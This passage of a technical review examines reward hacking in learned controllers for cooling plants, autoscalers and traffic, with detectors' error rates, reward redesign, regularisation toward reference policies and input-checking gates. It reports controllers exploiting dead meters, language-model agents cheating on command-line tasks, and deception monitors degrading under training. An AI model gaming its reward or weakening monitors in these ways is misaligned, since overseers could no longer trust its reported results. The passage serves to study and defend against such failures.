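| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
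| Merging traffic, speed counts only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merging traffic, average speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The two averages did little better than guessing when the policy parks cars on the slip road, even though a person watching the simulation would notice the parked cars at once. The scores are also rough, because seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to rank, so a single pair changes the score by almost five points.

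Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector catches). They chose the threshold for each detector afterwards to give the best possible score. So many of the policies were problematic that flagging all of them would have matched that score in 5 of the 15 combinations of task and detector.

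A more basic weakness is that distance doesn't show whether a new policy is better or worse than the trusted one, since an improved policy also differs from it. In their nightly tests of the hotel controller, Ali and colleagues measure both distance and direction. They measure how far each proposed valve position is from the one the existing system chose. Among proposals that differ by at least 5 percentage points, they also count the share that differ in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further in a hot room. Distance alone was enough to reveal that an early version of their learning method had drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing system. They have not yet reported results for the current version.

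### Detectors of reward hacking and their error rates

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran a much larger test. They trained five algorithms in 15 simulated environments, including Atari games, walking robots and grids, and recorded 15,247 episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of these as hacked or not. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By their labels, 21.3% of the episodes contained hacking.

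A combination of six detectors reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on the labelled episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted an unlabelled episode as hacked when at least three detectors agreed that it was. They acknowledge that this method is circular and give no accuracy figures for the unlabelled episodes.

Precision depends heavily on how common hacking is. If a share q of episodes is hacked, R is the recall and F is the share of honest episodes that the detector wrongly flags, then

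$$\text{precision} = \frac{qR}{qR + (1-q)F}$$

The published figures imply that the false positive rate, F, is about 6.1%. If only 1% of episodes were hacked, 10,000 episodes would include 100 hacked ones. The detectors would catch 82 of them and also flag 603 honest episodes. Precision would fall from 78.4% to 12%, even with the same recall and false positive rate. Shihab and colleagues note that a stricter threshold can raise precision to between 85% and 90%, with recall of 65% to 70%. But at a 1% hacking rate, even 90% precision at 65% recall would fall to about 25%.

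Such a detector could still save work as a first filter. A person who reviewed the 685 flagged episodes would read 7% of the total and find most of the hacking. The detector would be a poor basis for shutting down a plant automatically, since seven in eight alarms would be false.

The detectors also need information that many operators lack. One compares the proxy reward with the true objective through their ratio, and another through their correlation over 50 steps. The kinds of hacking these two target made up 71% of the hacking the experts found. A plant operator who cannot measure the objective continuously could not run either detector. A third detector looks for reward tampering through sudden spikes and other odd patterns in the reward. A power meter that drops to zero would produce the same pattern without any hacking, so an alarm from this detector might indicate a faulty meter.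 Shihab and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

More recent detectors analyse the text a language-model agent writes. Belenky, Itria and Johns (*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, 2026) trained a small network on a laptop to recognise cheating in transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks. Its AUC was 0.947 on 690 test transcripts. It caught 83% of the hacked transcripts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, caught 71% at the same false-positive rate on a slightly different selection. They roughly estimate that each GPT-5.4 verdict cost about ten thousand times as much as one from their network.

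About a third of the test transcripts were hacked. At that rate, 89% of the small network's alarms would be right, but if 1% of transcripts were hacked, only 14% would be right.

The network relied mostly on the agents' written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text and left the commands and their output, it detected only 8.5% of the hacks. A second network, trained from the start without the reasoning, detected 23%. After another model rewrote the reasoning in neutral technical language, the original network missed 7 of 30 hacked transcripts that it had previously detected.

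The way the data were made may have exaggerated this reliance. The hacked transcripts came from agents instructed to cheat, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to cheating. The honest transcripts were not rewritten, so the network may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style as well as the hacking. The reported tests do not separate the two. The result without reasoning is the relevant one for a controller that sets valves or traffic lights, because such a controller produces only actions.

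### An outcome measure that the controller cannot affect

None of these detectors can replace measuring the outcome itself. To be trustworthy, that measurement should not be used in the reward, and the controller should not be able to influence the instrument.

When the compressor trips its own power meter, the resulting dropouts make the action that uses 25% more energy appear to use 12.5% less. A manager who checks the new policy against the same meter will therefore wrongly conclude that it saves energy. The electricity company's meter would show the increase, unless the compressor's jolt disturbed it too.

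A measure can lose its value even if nobody trains on it directly. The Aether Research paper *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026) examined this in language models. Training a model against a monitor that was itself a language model sometimes weakened a different kind of monitor, which detects deception from the model's internal activity. The reverse also happened. These experiments are preliminary, but they mean that we need to test whether a second measure is independent of the first. A plant could have the same problem if the reward uses one thermometer in a room and the check uses another a metre away, since a vent aimed at the first may cool both.

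An independent measure can also be incomplete. If a controller shuts every valve, an accurate meter will show that it saved energy, so comfort has to be checked separately. That check could use thermometers whose readings the controller does not receive, or the occupants' own reports, which Mulayim and colleagues collected in the house in Indiana.

Energy savings are harder to measure than energy use, because no meter can record what the building would have used under the old controls. Ali and colleagues estimate this with a separate statistical baseline, under the principle that verification needs an instrument "the system cannot touch". The saving on day d is

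$$S_d = \hat E_d - E_d$$

where E_d is the metered energy and Ê_d is the baseline's prediction. They fitted the baseline only to days when the ordinary building system was in charge, and it takes no signal from the learned controller. Most of its predictions depend on outdoor temperature and humidity, which no valve can change.

They tested the baseline on held-out days when the ordinary system was running, so the true saving was zero. Over one held-out period of 46 days, the predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total. The match was this close partly by luck, because the typical daily error on held-out periods was between 8.6% and 13.1% of average use. If such errors were independent, they would usually make a 46-day total wrong by 1% to 2%.

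The baseline failed its test for bias on a 43-day validation period, with an average error of 7.85% against a limit of 5%. Ali and colleagues attribute this to a change in the building, which used 26% more energy in December 2025 than a year earlier at the same peak heat and humidity. An error of that size could hide a real saving or create a false one. Refitting the baseline on a longer history reduced the total error on another held-out period from 6.05% to 1.38%, so it needs regular updates. Those updates have to exclude days when the learned controller is operating the building, or its effects would become part of the baseline.

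No savings by the learned controller had yet been verified against the baseline. The baseline was tested at one hotel while the controller ran in shadow mode at another, so the controller had not changed any energy use. Ali and colleagues calculate that a live trial would need about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence. Measuring a 5% saving would take about four months.

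## Redesigning the reward

Ali and colleagues stopped their hotel valves from profiting by closing with a small change to the reward. Energy use above a target costs points, but use below it earns nothing. Their full formula for each five-minute step is

$$R_t = 0.4\,C_{t+1} + 0.6\,U_{t+1} - c_s\frac{|a_t-a_{t-1}|}{\Delta_{\max}} - w_v\frac{a_t}{100}$$

C is a comfort score, which is 0 within half a degree of the desired temperature and falls to −1 at two degrees off. The valve opening a_t is a percentage, and the last two terms charge for moving the valve and for opening it. The energy score U compares the metered energy E with a target T:

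$$U = \begin{cases} -\alpha\,(E-T) & \text{if } E \ge T \\ \beta\,(T-E) & \text{if } E < T \end{cases}$$

The fix is to set β to zero. α is 2.5 for air handling units and 1.5 otherwise, and fan-coil units in guest rooms have no energy term.

Suppose readings run from 0 to 1, the target is 0.2 and α is 1.5. A correct reading of 0.5 contributes 0.6 × (−1.5 × 0.3) = −0.27 to the reward. If the meter fails and reads 0, the reading contributes 0. With a bonus of the same slope (β = 1.5), it would have contributed +0.18. Removing the bonus therefore cuts the gain from a failed meter from 0.45 to 0.27, but the reward still doesn't penalize the energy the plant used while the meter read 0.

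That is sometimes not enough. The compressor that uses 0.75 where the alternative uses 0.60 knocks out the meter 30% of the time. Its energy score is −0.825 when the meter works and 0 when the meter fails, which averages to 0.7 × (−0.825) = −0.58. The alternative scores −0.60, so training still prefers the compressor. The failure rate above which training prefers the compressor rises only from 20% to 27%. A higher target of T = 0.3 would raise that rate to 33%, but the controller would then have no reason to save energy below 0.3. Ali and colleagues set the target low enough that only 5% of active steps fall below it.

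The penalty for opening the valve gives some protection against a faulty meter, because it depends on the controller's own command and not on the meter reading. No term in the reward protects against a thermometer stuck at a comfortable value.

Even when every instrument works, the controller can still trade comfort for energy. On the same scale, an air handling unit that uses 0.27 more than its target loses as many points as it would for the worst discomfort. The comfort score stops falling at two degrees, so a room five degrees too warm loses no more points than a room two degrees too warm. In one simulated training run, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of steps in that flat region, where slightly better comfort did not raise the comfort score.

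### Conditions instead of weights

Khilji and colleagues argue that such trades are a mistake even if every measurement is perfect. A service target, such as a maximum response time, is a condition the system must meet, and they call treating it as one term in a sum a "category error". In the autoscaler reward of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the penalty for missing the target equals the penalty for running 100 pods, so the controller earns more reward by accepting a miss whenever preventing it would take more than 100.

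Khilji and colleagues recommend a constrained decision process instead. The controller maximises its reward R subject to a limit d on a separate cost C, such as the share of steps that miss the target:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi,C) \le d$$

Training commonly replaces the limit with a penalty λ(J(π,C) − d) and raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit. Designers then don't have to decide in advance how many pods a miss is worth, but they still have to choose the limit d. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

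The weights also matter less in Khilji and colleagues' data than you would expect from their argument. They raised the weight on configuration changes from 0.01 to 0.30 in the cost function they used to compare autoscalers. This widened the hand-written controller's lead from 99 to 487 units when there were no disturbances, but no weight they tried changed which autoscaler did best in any condition.

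A constraint is only as reliable as the sensor that checks it. If the limit is 26 °C and the thermometer sticks at 23 °C, the constraint will count as satisfied however hot the room gets.

A sensor stuck at a high value can do more harm under a constraint than under fixed weights. Suppose a building has eight zones, the limit applies to their total discomfort, and one thermometer sticks at 31 °C. The stuck reading adds five degrees to the total at every step, whatever the controller does. With fixed weights, this constant doesn't affect which action is best. But if the constraint's limit is below five degrees, the policy can never meet it, and λ keeps rising. The controller then uses more and more energy for tiny improvements in the seven zones whose readings still respond.

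A constraint on service quality also does not stop the controller from cutting down to a single pod when a backend is dead, because every step misses the target anyway. A minimum pod count would prevent this, because the software can count the pods it has requested without measuring response times.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and the reward may be wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a controller should treat the written reward as evidence about the objective rather than as its definition. The paper assumes that the designer chose the reward because it produced good behaviour in the environment they had in mind.

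In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable facts about a course of action ξ, such as time spent on grass. If w* are the true weights and w̃ the written ones, the chance that a designer writes w̃ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here φ(ξ) are the features, and the average is over the behaviour that w̃ produces in the design environment. β measures how well the designer writes rewards. Bayes' rule inverts the formula to give a probability for each possible set of true weights. If the design environment had no lava, rewards that penalise lava fit the evidence as well as rewards that ignore it.

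The controller then samples several plausible sets of weights and plans for the worst of them at each step. A state whose value is uncertain looks bad under at least one sample, so the controller avoids it.

The main experiment, now nearly ten years old, used small grids called Lavaland. The designer's grid was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a target to reach. The test grid was 5% lava, which the written reward did not cover. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that took the reward literally touched lava in more runs than one that inferred the objective. Inferring the objective still helped when no input identified lava and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse if a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target had labelled the squares first. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the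 inferring robot did worse because the objective was harder to infer from labels than from raw measurements.

One version of the test resembles a sensor fault. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in the design grid, but in the test grid one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

The same reasoning would apply to a plant with two power meters that had always agreed. A reward based on the second meter would have produced the same behaviour as the written reward, which uses the first. If the compressor disables the first meter, the readings are 0 and 0.75. The worst plausible reward is then −0.75, so the controller prefers the alternative at −0.60.

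With only one meter, the method doesn't help, because a reading of zero is familiar from nights when the plant is off and so isn't treated as uncertain. The method can also fail if the compressor was already disabling the meter in the design environment, because it would treat the resulting behaviour as something the designer had seen and approved.

Even when the method works, its caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about such cases. The inference also requires solving many planning problems, which limited the tests to small grids. It can find the true reward only if some weighted sum of the features comes close to that reward.

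### Staying close to a reference policy

The method of Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't try to infer the objective. It limits how far a new policy may depart from a reference policy, such as the existing controller, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero. The measure of departure is based on how much time each policy spends in each state taking each action, written μ(s,a), with later steps discounted:

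$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

This is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours something the reference policy rarely did. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the true reward R and the proxy R̃ satisfy

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

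where J is the average reward per step and each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy is truly better than the old one. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²). The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty.

The earlier plant with 100 states and one dead meter illustrates this. The reference policy spends 1% of its time in the state with the dead meter, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is −1. Under that policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.83. A policy that always stays in the dead-meter state has a χ² of 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. With λ = 0.286, its score falls from 2 to −0.85, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.51. The table shows the best policy under each objective if the controller can divide its time among the states in any way.

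| Training objective | Time with the dead meter | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 1% | 0.48 |
| Proxy alone | 100% | −1.00 |
| Proxy with penalty, r = 0.83 | 5.7% | 0.89 |
| Proxy with penalty, r wrongly set to 0.99 | 100% | −1.00 |

When the correlation r is set correctly, the true reward nearly doubles, although the controller still spends more time with the dead meter than the reference policy did. Setting r to 0.99 makes the penalty only a quarter as strong, which is too weak to give any protection.

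An engineer could easily make that mistake, because the proxy is exactly right except when the meter is dead. If the engineer estimates r by checking the real state of the plant at 50 random times, there is a 61% chance that none of the checks will happen while the meter is dead, and the estimate will then be 1. Checking against the same meter would not reveal the fault.

If the reference policy encounters the fault often, the true correlation, r, falls. If the policy spent 10% of its time with the dead meter, and that much less in good states, r would be 0.05 and the penalty would keep the new policy close to the reference policy. At 20%, r would be negative and the bound would not apply.

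If the reference policy never encountered the faulty state, the formula for χ² divides by zero. The bound applies only to policies that do nothing the reference policy hasn't done, so in theory the method rules out the faulty state completely. It also rules out any improvement that the reference policy never tried.

### Why visited states matter more than action probabilities

Developers of language models commonly use a simpler penalty, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. In a long task, small differences in those probabilities can add up. Suppose the reference policy trips a meter in 0.1% of steps, and a technician has a 10% chance of resetting it in each later step. The meter is then dead about 1% of the time. A policy that trips it in 1% of steps differs from the reference by less than one percentage point in each decision, but its meter is dead about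 9% of the time.

Laidlaw and colleagues saw this in simulated diabetes treatment. A policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, which kept the action probabilities close, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also proved that penalties on action probabilities alone can almost never guarantee a minimum true reward.

The table compares the usual penalty with theirs. Each figure is the median true reward of five training runs, and higher is better.

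| Task | Reference policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The usual penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also grows much more slowly than χ² when a policy moves into states the reference policy rarely visits. For a policy that stays in a state the reference policy visits 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and χ² is 99. If the reference policy visits that state 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence only doubles to 9.2, while χ² rises to 9,999. In the language-model task, each reply counts as one action, so comparing actions is the same as comparing visited states. In that task, the χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and the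 KL penalty raised it to 16.81.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report results at each method's best penalty strength, which they needed the true reward to find. The method also missed much of the possible gain in the epidemic task, where a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. Nobody can calculate χ² exactly in a large system, so an operator would need many records of the reference policy and a second neural network trained to distinguish that policy's behaviour from the new one's.

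### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same correlation but don't rely on a single proxy. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\,\in\,\mathcal{R}_r}\ J(\pi,R)$$

Searching all such functions would be impossible, but the worst one has a closed formula. If z is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the controller has to maximise

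$$r\,z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}$$

This resembles the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues, but subtracting z² makes the penalty lighter for departures that the proxy explains. In the plant with 100 states, the best policy spends 3.9% of its time with the dead meter and earns a true reward of 0.92, slightly better than before. The dead meter happens to be exactly the kind of error that the worst-case calculation is designed for. If r is wrongly set to 0.99, the best policy under this method also spends all its time with the dead meter.

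Liu and colleagues repeated the five tasks with both methods. The table gives the worst case in standard deviations of the reward, with the reference policy at 0. For some tasks, the true rewards are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

| Task | True reward: reference / Laidlaw / worst-case training | Worst case: Laidlaw / worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 / −666 / −750 | −19,600 / −268 |
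| Epidemic | −12.01 / −12.84 / −11.01 | −5,310,000 / −63 |
| Blood glucose | −79,700 / −49,700 / −48,200 | −27.5 / −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 / 16.51 / 16.32 | −1.84 / −0.10 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 / 9.10 / 8.24 | −1.51 / −1.37 |

Worst-case training did better on the worst case every time, as expected, since it was trained on that quantity. It lowered the true reward in three of the five tasks. Every worst case is still below zero, so none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. Any such guarantee also holds only if r is right, and Liu and colleagues chose r by trying several values. In the traffic task, training with r = 0.9 instead of 0.3 lowered the worst case, measured at r = 0.3, from −268 to −95,100.

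They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This leaves fewer bad rewards to prepare for, and the worst case among them was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic, the two tasks where they tried it. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the test used the true reward's features, some of which the controller had not trained with.

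The tomato grid, with its misleading sprinkler, is the closest of these tasks to a sensor fault. The reference policy's proxy reward was 6.37 and its true reward was 5.96, so it had sometimes stood in the sprinkler. After training with either method, the two rewards were equal, which means the robot no longer collected any false reward. This is a better result than in the worked example, where the controller still uses the dead meter a little.

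The method of Laidlaw and colleagues did not fully keep policies out of states that the reference policy never visited, though in theory it should. In traffic, policies trained with it still spent about 0.04% of their time in such states, because the second network had not trained long enough to detect them. Longer training halved that share, and worst-case training, which also used the longer schedule, eliminated it. In the epidemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unvisited states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed some.

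Both methods also depend on what the controller records as a state. If the only input is a power meter, χ² doesn't reveal a dead meter, because the readings were also zero every night under the reference policy. If the inputs include compressor speeds and water temperatures, the penalty works much like a check for inconsistent sensors, because zero power with the compressors running rarely or never occurred under the reference policy.

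### Discounting uncertain rewards

Instead of comparing a new policy with an old one, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the value of actions whose rewards are in doubt. The controller trains five estimators of each action's value and also receives several human ratings of its reward. It then chooses the action with the highest score

$$\frac{m}{1+\lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m+\beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

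where m is the average estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among the estimators and σ_h the disagreement among the human raters. Singha sets λ to 2 and both weights to 0.5. An action valued at 12 with a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 4, so a certain 5 beats it. The method assumes that large reward errors occur only where uncertainty is high.

In the main experiment, a program navigated a 10 × 10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three traps that gave 4 points each but were bad for the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard algorithm visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. An algorithm with a cost constraint that didn't cover the traps visited them 4,301 times, so the constraint gave no protection.

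The raters were simulated, and one was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the uncertainty signal marked the traps by design. On a smaller grid, discounting by the estimators' disagreement alone still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the raters.

A method can also avoid traps and still fail at the task. Each step on the large grid deducted 0.1 points and an episode lasted at most 80 steps, so any episode that reached the goal earned at least 2 points. The method averaged 1.23, so some episodes, and probably most, never reached the goal. On a simulated walking robot, Singha treated a return of about 110 as stable walking and the 350 that other algorithms reached as a sign of exploitation. By that standard, a method that learned less would also look safe. Training takes two to three times as much computation as with a single estimator.

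The formula also has a problem with plants whose reward is minus the energy used. Dividing a negative number by something larger than 1 brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty makes an action with a negative reward look better. Singha proves that the discount penalises uncertainty only for positive values. In the compressor example with simple energy rewards, the compressor's recorded rewards averaged −0.525, against −0.60 for the alternative. If their spread, 0.34, counts as rater disagreement, the compressor's score improves to −0.39. Adding 1 to every reward reverses the order, with 0.35 for the compressor and 0.40 for the alternative.

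Even with positive rewards, the discount works only if the fault causes disagreement among the estimators. A new fault may do this, because the estimators have no data on it and can differ widely. But if the meter reads zero every time the compressor starts, all five estimators learn from the same zeros and come to agree. Human raters who judge the plant by its meter will agree as well.

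## Checking inputs, training with faults and handing back control

When every estimator and rater relies on the same false reading, the remaining protections are outside the reward. The most basic is a rule for what to assume when a reading is missing.

### What to assume about a silent server

Suppose an autoscaler runs 10 servers with a target of 50% processor use. Six servers report 40% and the other four report nothing. The standard rule multiplies the current number of servers by the average reading and divides by the target, so the result depends on how the software handles the four missing readings.

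| Assumption about the silent servers | Average | Calculation | New number of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are at 0% | 24% | 10 × 24/50 = 4.8 | 5 |
| They are like the others, so leave them out | 40% | 10 × 40/50 = 8 | 8 |
| They are exactly at the target | 44% | 10 × 44/50 = 8.8 | 9 |

Counting silent servers as having zero load removes half the servers because of a telemetry fault. Leaving them out of the calculation is reasonable if reports go missing at random, but a server may also stop reporting because it is too busy. If the four silent servers were really at 90%, the load would require 12 servers. Nine would run at 67% and eight at 75%, but five could not carry the load because each would have to run at 120%.

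The cautious rule in the last row comes from the Kubernetes documentation. If the readings from the reporting servers would lead to a cut, the autoscaler assumes that the servers that aren't reporting are at the target. If the readings would lead to an increase, it assumes those servers are at 0%. Both assumptions make the change smaller. The autoscaler does nothing if the new average is within 10% of the target or would reverse the direction of the change. Here the new average is 12% below the target, so the autoscaler removes one server.

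The assumption of 0% for increases is more debatable. Suppose six of the ten servers report 80% and the other four are silent. If the silent four are equally busy, the service needs 16 servers, but the rule calculates an average of 48% and changes nothing. It adds no servers until the six average about 92%. Assuming 0% makes sense for new servers that are still starting up, and it guards against runaways like Buildkite's, but it is wrong for busy servers that have only lost their telemetry.

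Doing nothing whenever data are missing is also unsafe. A Red Hat bug record describes earlier autoscalers that skipped scaling if they could not get metrics for some pods, so dead or newly created pods could block scaling.

The software may also differ from the documented rule. When the target is a percentage, as it is here, an older copy of the source code (Kubernetes, 2016) counts a silent server as using 100% of the processor time it requested, not 100% of the target. The average is then 64%, which would reverse the direction of scaling, so all 10 servers stay. For metrics that are not percentages, the same code uses the target and gives 9 servers. An operator who needs to know what a service will do when its telemetry fails should therefore test it.

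A learned controller needs a similar rule, but the rule is harder to write. High processor use clearly means more servers are needed, whereas in a cooling plant with dozens of inputs and a dozen outputs, it is hard to tell which assumed value for a missing reading is the cautious one. One option is to run the policy with both a low and a high plausible value, and to change a setting only if both runs produce the same change.

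### Two cooling plants under a learned controller

Luo and colleagues had to deal with missing and false readings on live equipment. They ran the three-month trials at their two sites with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems, and switched daily between the learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules. To make the comparison behind the 9% and 13% savings fair, they excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The hand-written rules had also been tuned for the trials, so savings at an average plant might be larger. But the controller saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, so a trial in midsummer might have shown smaller savings.

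Every five minutes the controller considered up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 limits on its own commands. Ten neural networks predicted energy use and 24 measured quantities that also had limits, such as water temperature. The controller kept a combination a only if

$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

where μ_c is the average prediction for a measured quantity, σ_c is the disagreement among the networks and u is the upper limit. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement, and 5% of the time it explored a promising but uncertain one. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, partly because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.

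Software can guarantee that a command stays within its limits of 40 and 52 °F, but it can keep the water below 45 °F only if the predictions are right, and can confirm that it has done so only if the thermometer is right.

The researchers recalculated some of the missing, impossible, jumping and stuck readings in the training data from other measurements and dropped the rest. During live control, automatic checks caught many faults, and the software filled short gaps with a reading from a set look-back period. The right length for this period depends on how fast the true value can change. If it changes by at most v a minute and an error of e is tolerable, an old reading is usable for e/v minutes. That is five minutes, or one missing reading, for water that can warm by 0.2 °F a minute with a tolerance of 1 °F, and half an hour for outdoor air that changes by 4 °F an hour with a tolerance of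 2 °F.

Some faults passed the checks, and the team found them only by watching the learned controller closely or after the plant had already switched back to its hand-written rules. Those rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if a measured quantity broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if the controller produced no action. A bug or conflicting limits could also leave the controller without an action, so not every return was a response to a fault. Either company could also stop the controller by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the controller could resume.

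The learned controller kept most measured quantities within their limits about as often as the hand-written rules did. The trials were too short to test each protection separately, so they cannot show which ones mattered.

### The thermometer that the controller trusted

In one case the controller learned to compensate for a miscalibrated sensor. Each chiller used its own thermometer to bring its water to the temperature the controller set. Another thermometer measured the water in the common supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the pipe reading was 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to 45 °F and saved the energy of cooling the water more than necessary.

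The controller trusted the thermometer in the pipe because the limit applied to that reading. The data show only that the two thermometers differed by 2 °F, which could have several causes:

| Error of chiller thermometer | Error of pipe thermometer | True temperature when set to 45 °F | True temperature when set to 47 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 °F | 0 | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| +1 °F | −1 °F | 44 °F | 46 °F |
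| 0 | −2 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F |

The pipe thermometer reads 43 °F and then 45 °F in every row. If it were faulty, the same learned correction would supply water up to 2 °F warmer than the limit allows. The automatic return would not respond, because it relies on the same reading. The energy meter would record a real saving, but part of it would come from providing less cooling than the building's managers had asked for.

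Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to miscalibration. They show that the chiller thermometers were recalibrated at one point, which suggests that those thermometers were at fault. Another clue would be how many chiller thermometers differ from the pipe thermometer. If three all read 2 °F higher, a single error in the pipe thermometer is a simpler explanation than three equal errors.

Repairing the sensor can make a previously correct adjustment wrong. Once a technician recalibrates the chiller's thermometer, a setting of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F. Daily retraining would correct the adjustment only slowly, because most of the examples would still come from before the repair. The pipe thermometer would at least show the error, and the automatic return could then take over.

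### Deployments before and since

Luo and colleagues built on a system that already controlled cooling in several of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported average energy savings of about 30% compared with past performance. The system discarded low-confidence actions, and a local control system checked each command again before execution. If the learned controller broke a safety limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Gamble and Gao kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

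*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the two trials with Trane as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and calls them live experiments rather than a broad, lasting roll-out. It excludes Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, though Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to Google's. Whether a controller uses reinforcement learning or predictive control matters little for sensor faults, because both choose actions from predictions based on the same readings.

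*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that ran air-cooling units in a production data centre during 2,000 hours of experiments. The controller cut the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking any safety or operating limit. This is good evidence about how it performs in normal operation but weaker evidence about faults, because a breach appears in the records only if a working sensor measures it.

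Meta trained its controller in a simulator. According to its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), a policy that learned on the live system could have breached service requirements or let equipment overheat.

Trane has continued with related methods. ESG Post's *AI pilot cuts energy use 15% at AWS sites* reports that BrainBox AI, which Trane now owns, cut energy use by nearly 15% at three Amazon grocery fulfilment centres. Amazon planned to extend the system to more than 30 other sites. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a predictive controller that uses learned forecasts and achieved savings of up to 19% in early tests.

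Some designs correct a learned controller's actions after it has chosen them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a cooling controller that began by imitating existing behaviour. Separate software then adjusted its commands. This design reduced temperature violations far more than changing the reward did, and still saved substantial power.

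### Limiting what one bad reading can do

Ali and colleagues use fixed software before and after the learned parts of their hotel system. One of those parts, a forecaster, predicts the next temperature for each unit and updates itself every five minutes, so any bad reading is also a bad training example. The system runs five checks, which Ali and colleagues call gates, on each reading before it reaches the model.

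| Gate | What it does |
|---|---|
| Missing reading | Fills a gap from the same unit's readings at the same time on earlier days |
| Range | Clips temperatures to physical limits and other values to their usual spread |
| Tensor | Replaces anything that is not a finite number with zero |
| Learning | Blocks updates that are not finite numbers and caps the size of the rest |
| Lifecycle | Rejects faulty cycles, saves the model safely and refuses to load a model that does not fit the software |

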